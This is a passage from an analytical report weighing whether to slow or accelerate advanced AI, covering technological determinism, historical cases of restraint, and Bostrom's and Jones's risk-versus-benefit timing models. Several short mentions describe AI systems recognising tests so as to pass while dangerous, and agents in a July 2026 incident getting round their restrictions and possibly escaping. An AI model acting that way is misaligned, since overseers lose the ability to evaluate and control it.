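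Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Kelly (2010) had already concluded from such pairs that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

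Barnett and colleagues add that separate civilisations arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had been developing apart from his for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency and professional armies.

Cases in which two people independently invented the same thing are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had taken up another career, people would still have had telephones, perhaps a few months later. But both inventors in each pair were trying to succeed, and neither faced a law against it, so these cases do not show what happens when a whole profession or several governments decide to hold back. A list of such inventions also omits anything that nobody tried to make.

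The comparison with the Aztecs shows that societies can develop the same technology at very different times. The Spaniards had steel swords and guns, and the Aztecs did not. Even if the Aztecs would have developed both eventually, the delay mattered a great deal to them.

Barnett and colleagues also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they take the short gap as a sign that invention follows quickly once the conditions are in place. If so, the supply of chips largely determined when GPT-4 was trained, and governments can affect that supply.

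They write that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible but that barriers "only delay the inevitable", so they do not claim that the date is fixed. Their stronger claims are that humanity cannot give up a technology with huge, quick advantages, and that AI will eventually replace workers, not just assist them. Someone who cleans rooms with better tools still has to be in each room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They think this holds for almost every job, so they expect full automation to prevail wherever companies compete.

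Competition selects the cheapest form of a technology that the law allows. A country could, for example, require a human doctor to approve every prescription even if a machine were better at it. Barnett and colleagues would answer that such a country would fall behind others, so their claim about the form a technology takes also depends on what rival countries do.

Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the claim that progress cannot be stopped treats humanity's poor ability to coordinate as permanent, although a better organised civilisation could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also rejects total determinism and thinks that differential technological development can work. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technodeterminist but is only half persuaded by Mechanize, noting that its claim that automation will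 turn out well takes up a paragraph and a half and comes without evidence.

### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote an essay for people who feared AI but had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning have progressed much more slowly than they could have, because people worried about safety or ethics. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose.

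Grace also criticises people for treating any force above zero as if it were unlimited, for example by dismissing a delay as worthless because it can't last for ever. It is easy to make the same mistake about Land's feedback loop, which could be real but weak. She argues that even a year's delay would be worthwhile, because some of the world's eight billion people might use it to make AI safer, and because politics and public opinion can change quickly. She tentatively guesses that slowing AI down is a good idea, but mainly wants people to consider it.

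She also argues that developers have no more reason to build an AI that would probably kill them than to eat sand. Restraint would then depend mostly on developers understanding the danger, although some might still misjudge it or be willing to take the risk.

In a later forum post, *We can prevent progress*, Grace asks whether people who say nobody can slow technology down also think nobody can speed it up. She also objects to the word "progress", which ordinarily means things are getting better. Calling every new tool progress makes anyone who opposes one sound opposed to improvement.

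A commenter under the post accepts that people have stopped other technologies but doubts that they can stop superintelligence. He argues that none of Grace's cases combined all three of the obstacles he sees: the danger lacks political salience, scientific consensus and a convincing example; stopping would have massive economic costs; and it would require fast global coordination. Another commenter replies that the first obstacle only shows that the arguments have not won yet, and that public concern is rising. He adds that stopping would mean forgoing gains, not damaging the existing economy, since nobody proposes taking away today's models.

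The objection about salience is now the weakest of the three. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a concrete example of lost control, although nobody died, and most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The objection about the need for fast global coordination is harder to answer.

Lists of cases cannot show how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, but says many need much more investigation. Some of these technologies may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons, and Grace herself suspects that chemical weapons may not be very useful. The examples still refute the claim that restraint never happens. To judge whether restraint could work for AI, one has to look at why it worked elsewhere.

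### What made restraint possible

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California a year later, they replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which still prohibited some experiments. The field was small, researchers relied on public money, and no large industry yet had profits to lose. The rules had little effect on secret work, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

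Many countries adopted similar limits on human cloning and the genetic editing of babies without first negotiating an agreement. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. This is a good reply, because a company can profit from a better AI model within months.

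Both sides of the argument cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues point out that many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it, while Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination. Restraint did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons but did limit their spread. Nine countries have them today, and many others could have built them. Treaties and alliances helped, as did the need for enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce, especially in secret.

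| | DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of holding back | Small at the time | Small for decades | Large for a state that fears attack | Large and immediate |
| Visibility | High in open laboratories, low in secret ones | Fairly high, since it needs doctors and a birth | High for most fuel plants and tests | High for big data centres, low for the work inside them |
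| Suppliers | Few laboratories with the skills | Many clinics could learn | Few sources of bomb fuel | Few makers of advanced chips, but many owners of chips |
| Military value | Unclear | Almost none | Very high | High |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons more than the other two cases, so the nuclear precedent favours controlling a scarce ingredient over relying on developers' consciences. But ordinary businesses also use the chips that train frontier models, whereas bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses. A thief could also copy a finished model, since it is a computer file, and better methods keep reducing the need for chips.

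Barnett and colleagues cite two controls that failed because people could copy the restricted technology. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online. AI methods could spread the same way. A stolen chip design is much less useful, because the thief would still need one of the few factories in the world that can make the chip.

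Countries sometimes hold back from a technology even when it could be very valuable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, yet no country has deployed it at scale. However, a country would not gain a large lead by deploying it first, because the whole world would share the benefits of a cooler climate. With AI, by contrast, the country or company that develops the technology first expects to keep much of the advantage.

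### What follows if AI is inevitable

People who urge caution about technology sometimes believe more strongly than its enthusiasts that progress cannot be stopped. Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue* describes effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI, as believing that progress is almost unstoppable. They hope at best to slow it slightly and gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. Members of the progress movement, who are more enthusiastic about technology, tend to think that progress is fragile and needs protection.

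People who agree that powerful AI will come eventually can recommend at least three policies:

| Policy | What else it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Build it first | The outcome is better if we build it than if somebody else does |
| Prepare for it | Work done beforehand will improve the outcome |
| Control the scarce inputs | Limiting chips can change when AI arrives or who gets it |

Building AI first makes sense only if it matters who builds it. If two companies would produce equally safe systems on the same day and use them in the same way, neither would do the world any good by beating the other, even if one of them were certain to succeed. The belief that a less careful rival will build AI anyway gives a reason to build it first, but that reason depends on the rival being less careful as well as on AI being inevitable.

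The other argument for speeding up a technology seen as inevitable is that getting it sooner is better. In a separate part of their essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that people should speed up full automation because it would bring great wealth and cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. They finish by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change when full automation arrives. They therefore cannot dismiss a slowdown as impossible, and need to show that the benefits of automating sooner outweigh the added danger.

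They could still say that bringing the date forward is easier than pushing it back. Suppose that three developers would each build a powerful system, in 5, 6 and 8 years, so the world first gets it after 5 years. If the leader finishes two years sooner, the system arrives after 3 years. If the leader gives up, the second developer still builds it after 6 years, a delay of only one year. A larger delay takes cooperation or a limit on something they all need. If all three worked at two-thirds of their speed, the system would arrive after 7.5 years.

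The example assumes that the developers work independently, so it understates how much a halt by the leader would delay the system. Followers copy the leader's published methods and study its products. If the second developer needed seven years without that help, the leader's withdrawal would delay the system by two years instead of one.

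## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of extinction

If governments or companies can delay powerful AI by even a year or two, they need to judge whether the delay is worth it. People who die in the meantime lose whatever the technology would have given them, but the extra time may make it less likely that AI kills everyone. Nick Bostrom has written papers that point in opposite directions on this, and they differ mainly in whose lives they count. In 2003 he argued that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he published calculations in which it is often best to launch superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

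### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the observation that most of the energy stars give off goes unused. A civilisation that spread through space could use that energy to support people, so the later it spreads, the fewer people will ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If human minds ran on computers instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

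A utilitarian who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, because colonising space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom then argues that the same numbers support caution. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay technology by years or decades. A civilisation that could last a billion years loses a billionth of its future by starting a year late, and all of it by going extinct. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that future, or 10 million years of delay. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, he puts the figure at over 10 million years.

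In the toy calculation at the start of this report, c was the share of AI's value lost by waiting a year. On Bostrom's argument, c is about one in a billion. With a 10% chance of failure, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about one in a billion.

Delay could itself raise the risk of extinction, so putting safety first is not always a reason to go slowly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology in general usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely, partly because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

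The 10-million-year figure also depends on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives AI. If every century instead carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% would add about five years to that average, and so justify about five years of delay.

According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a fairly short dangerous period, after which the risk drops below 1% a century. He examines three arguments that humanity is in such a period and finds none of them convincing. Someone who expects aligned superintelligence to prevent wars and pandemics has a further reason to think so, but a case for extreme caution based on that reason relies on the same hopes for AI that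 accelerationists have.

### Possible people and people alive now

Bostrom's argument for putting safety first assumes an impersonal view, which counts the lives of possible future people when judging outcomes, even if those people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, who in arguments about AI are usually those now alive.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Theron Pummer defends a person-affecting view by asking whether any particular person would have a self-interested objection to what someone did. A drowning stranger would object to a passer-by who did nothing, but if a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no such child exists to object. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that the couple's decision leaves no existing person worse off.

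Both views have uncomfortable implications. An impersonal view can require people now alive to make great sacrifices to create others whose lives would be barely worth living. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong for a generation to enjoy itself and leave no descendants, if everyone in that generation was content with this.

The choice of view also affects how much it matters that AI might cure ageing. On impersonal theories, which count only total welfare, extending a life is no better in itself than replacing the person with someone new who is equally happy. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) points out that choosing between the two then depends only on which produces more welfare. So these theories make extinction look much worse, but they also make the deaths of old people during a delay matter less, because new people can live in their place.

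Bostrom considered the person-affecting view in 2003 too. If nobody now alive will live to see humanity spread through space, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. He compared this loss with world poverty and disease. On that assumption, preventing extinction would be very important but not more important than everything else.

However, he thought people should give at least a 1% chance to medical advances that would let some people alive today survive long enough to benefit. They might then live for billions of years. For that to happen, humanity would have to survive, and the technology would have to arrive before they died. Someone who cares only about existing people would therefore have to balance safety against speed.

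### When a 97% risk still raises life expectancy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only existing people count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so people are not safe in a world without superintelligence.

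His simplest model compares only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

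Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is much lower if AI improves medicine without curing ageing. If people could expect 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for life becoming better. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 67%.

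But a small chance of a very long life is enough to keep the limit high. If a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit 79%. So a person can doubt that AI will cure ageing and still get a high limit, provided an extra year is worth as much to someone who expects a thousand as to someone who expects ten.

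### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out waiting until AI is safer. The following simplified example shows how to decide when to stop waiting.

Let m be the share of people who die each year, which is 1/40, or 2.5%, if they have 40 years left on average. Let p be the chance that launching AI now kills everyone, and suppose safety research makes p fall at a rate k. If k is 0.1, p falls by roughly a tenth of its current level each year. This calculation ignores the value of the years people live while waiting, since these are few compared with 1,400.

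A year of waiting lowers the risk by about kp. It also means that a share m of people die before the launch. They lose only the chance that it would have gone well, so the cost is m(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile while kp is greater than m(1 − p), which is the same as

p > m/(k + m).

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to 0.025/0.125, or 20%, which takes about 9 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start will have died by then, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch still rises from 50% to 64%.

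If safety research achieves almost nothing (k = 0.01), people should stop waiting once the risk is 71% or lower. The launch risk is already below that, so they should launch at once. If safety research works very fast (k = 1), they should wait only about 3 years, until the risk is down to 2.4%.

Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model that also counts the years lived while waiting. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how long people should wait at different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

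| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
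| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These waits eventually end. If people repeat the calculation a year later, the risk is lower, so the remaining wait is a year shorter. In practice, they might still keep postponing the launch. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but never wants to do it right now.

The wait is much longer if m is the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity, rather than the chance that a person dies. The chance of extinction is the relevant number for someone who wants humanity to survive and thinks new people can replace those who die. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, against a transition risk, which people face once, when they launch superintelligence.

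The next table applies the simplified rule to both cases. The 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes is only an example, and the launch risk again starts at 50%.

| Rate k | Wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Risk at launch | Wait if humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 20% | 39 years | 1% |
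| 1 | 3 years | 2.4% | 6 years | 0.1% |

Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer, and still disagree by decades about when to launch it. One would launch after 9 years so that more people alive today live to receive the new medicine, while the other would wait 39 years to improve humanity's chance of surviving.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also warns that selfish people should accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes make extinction more likely. For example, a selfish developer might refuse to launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone, but might go ahead if a new technique cut that chance to 60%.

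### Discounting, diminishing value and age

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one now. Many people care less about what happens to them later, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one now. Under the paper's assumptions about death rates, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years at today's value, and 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the choice between now and never from 97% to about 44%.

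Bostrom also considers that an extra ten years may matter more to someone who expects to live for 30 years than to someone who expects to live for 1,390. Few people, for example, would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. The table shows how his results change as he adds these assumptions one at a time, starting from a 50% risk.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
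| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra life also has diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These assumptions hardly matter when safety improves quickly. But when it improves by 1% a year, the best wait is zero, 29 years, zero or 4.4 years, depending on the assumptions, even though the danger is the same in each case. Discounting favours waiting if life after the launch is longer but no better, because most of the extra years are far away. If life would also be much better, discounting favours launching sooner. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI and economic growth is also very sensitive to how quickly extra benefits lose value.

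The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. In the simplified example with k at 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch at once, even at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12 years, until the risk falls to 14%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gave extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off would therefore have a reason to launch earlier.

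One could object that an early death would be worse for the young, because an 80-year-old has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that old people may seem to have less to gain from living longer only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he supposes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

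### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at the same rate throughout, so Bostrom adds a model with two periods. In the first, developers have not yet built AI that can replace people in general, and safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems. In the second, developers have built the system but not yet released it widely. He expects rapid progress at the start of this period, because researchers can examine the system itself and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow after weeks or months, as they run out of easy problems.

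If that is right, a month's pause after developers have built the system adds more safety than a month's pause before. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, developers would normally take five years to build the system, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

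In another version, the pause depends on what researchers find. They do not know at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They test it repeatedly, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. If it passes, they usually launch within a year or two, and if it keeps failing, they wait longer. Waiting for test results is better than fixing a date in advance, but only if the tests are informative. A system that can recognize a test, as GPT-6 Astra often could, might pass and still be dangerous.

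All of these models also date the danger from the moment developers launch the system. Bostrom acknowledges there may be no single launch, and thinks the same reasoning applies to a more gradual process. But the OpenAI agents that got round their restrictions in July were still inside the company. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, it might do so during the pause, while researchers were studying it. Hurrying to build it would then bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

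The best plan changes again if medicine improves without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and lose no more people than they would in about ten years at today's death rates. But AI slightly weaker than superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

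He does not think the models alone justify a policy, because nobody can simply choose a date. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. A pause that exempts national security work could move development into the armed forces. A temporary ban could become permanent, or it could leave an overhang of unused computing power or methods that could produce a sudden jump in capability when the ban ended. He is less worried about a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

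### The deal that kills 97% of people

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk in his models could stand for the share of humanity expected to die when superintelligence is launched. A reader objected that this makes accepting a 97% risk that everyone dies equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, but almost everyone would find the second horrible.

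The reader added that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. A surviving 3% of people could have children and continue human civilisation, but nobody would be left if the gamble failed.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that a launch could raise life expectancy at that level of risk, and his later models include some of what it omits. He also saw a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

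The reply about the simple model is fair. But launching can also be the better choice in the later models when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching is better in the version without discounting once the risk has fallen to about 32%. The distinction between killing people and allowing technology to progress is also doubtful here, because a company that launched a system it knew to be this dangerous would be doing more than allowing progress. As for equality, a failed launch would make people equal only by killing everyone.

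### What people want besides a longer life

Besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to do well and humanity to continue, and some want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might accept an earlier one for hers.

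This does not cover a wish for humanity to continue, and even a modest wish can make a large difference. In the simplified example with k at 0.1, the best plan for existing people was to launch after 9 years at a 20% risk. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy under that plan for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 19 years, by which time the risk would be down to about 7%.

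It is hard to tell whether people would do this. Falling birth rates and heavy government borrowing for present spending could suggest that people care mostly about those already alive. But governments also plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste to stay safe for hundreds of years. People who care much less about future generations than about themselves may still not want to risk extinction for a longer life.

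Other critics said Bostrom leaves out outcomes worse than death. Whoever controls superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a very long life would then make things worse. Others thought he should have estimated how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, since he agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. Some also suggested preserving the brains of people who die, in case later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods preserve brains well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

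*Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, is the fullest criticism of the paper. Häggström counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, and was shocked that someone who had done so much to warn of existential risk would publish the paper. He objects that it considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

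Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, but he does not ask for everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. This is a good objection to the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate even if they think the operation would increase the patient's life expectancy.

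He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim would be that the world should move quickly towards superintelligence, and the modest one that it should do so if only existing people matter. Bostrom states this limitation clearly. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, and in the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that this work might never get done and that other important factors would affect the best date.

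In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has said that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. That is a good reason to do the calculations. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a policymaker who remembered only that would overlook the results' dependence on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view would change the results substantially. In the example with k at 0.1, it moved the launch from 9 years away to 39.

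### Acceleration without the very long term

Some accelerationists reject the argument of *Astronomical Waste* because they think nobody can predict how a policy will affect the next billion years. Experts disagree even about what a housing law will do in 20 years. Almost nobody would support a disastrous war because of a calculation that it would benefit people in the distant future. On this view, people should judge AI policy as they judge other policies, by its effects over the coming decades, which include faster medical progress and much greater wealth.

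One could answer that extinction is an unusually easy long-term effect to predict. Nobody knows what a housing law will do in a thousand years, but if humanity dies out, there will be no humans then. Some accelerationists reply that human extinction caused by AI would not end civilisation. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and might settle other galaxies. This would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the possible future lives in Bostrom's calculation could still exist as AI lives.

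This reply depends on whether the lives of those AI systems would be worth anything. If they had no experiences, nobody would benefit from their activity, even if it filled the galaxy. Accelerationists who make this argument see no reason why only biological brains could have experiences that matter. But even conscious AI systems might have miserable lives, or care about nothing that people think worthwhile. Someone who is unsure about this should count the loss of humanity as worse than the deaths of eight billion people, though perhaps not as bad as the loss of every possible future life.

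If we count only people now alive, the risk of extinction doesn't automatically outweigh the harm of delay, because any AI powerful enough to kill everyone would probably also be powerful enough to cure many diseases. One advocate of acceleration would accept a year's delay to lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one point.

Both judgements are reasonable on these terms. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in a decade. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives on average, and lowering it by one point would save 80 million. If AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The reduction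 needed is smaller if AI would prevent only some of those deaths, or if clinical trials would hold back the cures anyway.

Rejecting arguments about the very long term is not enough to justify acceleration. This advocate also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Someone who cared only about people now alive should still support a year's delay if they thought that a year of preparation would lower the risk by two percentage points.

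## Economic growth models that recommend speeding up or stopping

Bostrom's timing model treats superintelligence mainly as a way to live longer. Economists have asked a similar question about income, namely how large a chance of extinction people should accept for much faster growth. In Charles Jones's model, the answer is often "a few per cent at most". In Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth usually makes extinction less likely, so there is no trade-off. Both Jones and the Trammell–Aschenbrenner team get these results by assuming that extra wealth matters much less to people who are already rich. They differ mainly in how dangerous they think the world would be without new technology.

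### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an advanced AI. Each year that it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a constant chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner then switches the AI off, and if humanity has survived, consumption per person stays at that level forever.

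Another year of running the AI makes everyone richer but might kill them, so the planner needs to know how much they value staying alive. Let u(c) be a person's well-being at consumption c, with death counting as zero, and let u′(c) be the well-being that one more unit of consumption adds. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)).

The planner should keep the AI running as long as v(c) is less than g/δ. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. If the AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

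How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often use this formula for well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

The constant ū reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead. The curvature parameter γ (gamma) sets how steeply the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

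In the logarithmic case, if today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. The table shows how much the answer changes with the curvature. Jones did not report a result for a curvature of 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat as a central estimate in economics, so that row applies his formula to it.

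| Curvature γ | Consumption rises by a factor of | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Even in the logarithmic case, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise expected well-being by only about 12%. Well-being rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected well-being is 6.7.

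The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones says he made up the numbers for it. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curvatures is right. The same is true if the risk is 1% but the AI adds only 5% a year to consumption. Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy should therefore tolerate less danger from it, although such people often think the danger is smaller too.

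A safer AI can also raise the total risk, because the planner runs it for longer. In the logarithmic case, if the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner should run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%.

Poorer people would accept more risk for faster growth. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they consume in a year. For 10% growth, they would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, the average American up to about 1.7%, and someone twice as rich as the average American up to 0.8%. A single planner has to overrule some of them. Most of the world's people are much poorer than Americans, so a planner who used the average American's value of life would be more cautious than many people want.

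### Unlimited growth and longer lives

Some people expect AI that does its own research to cause a singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating until consumption has no limit. In the logarithmic case, where well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, well-being can then rise without limit, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

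But if γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c. The average American is at 6 today. Doubling their consumption would raise that to 6.5, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, unlimited wealth would be worth a one-in-seven (about 14%) chance of death. People will probably get richer without advanced AI, though. Jones's second model assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would slowly move people towards the same ceiling and so lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

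Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. In the second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. Without the AI, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What the AI delivers | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
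| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited growth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited growth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

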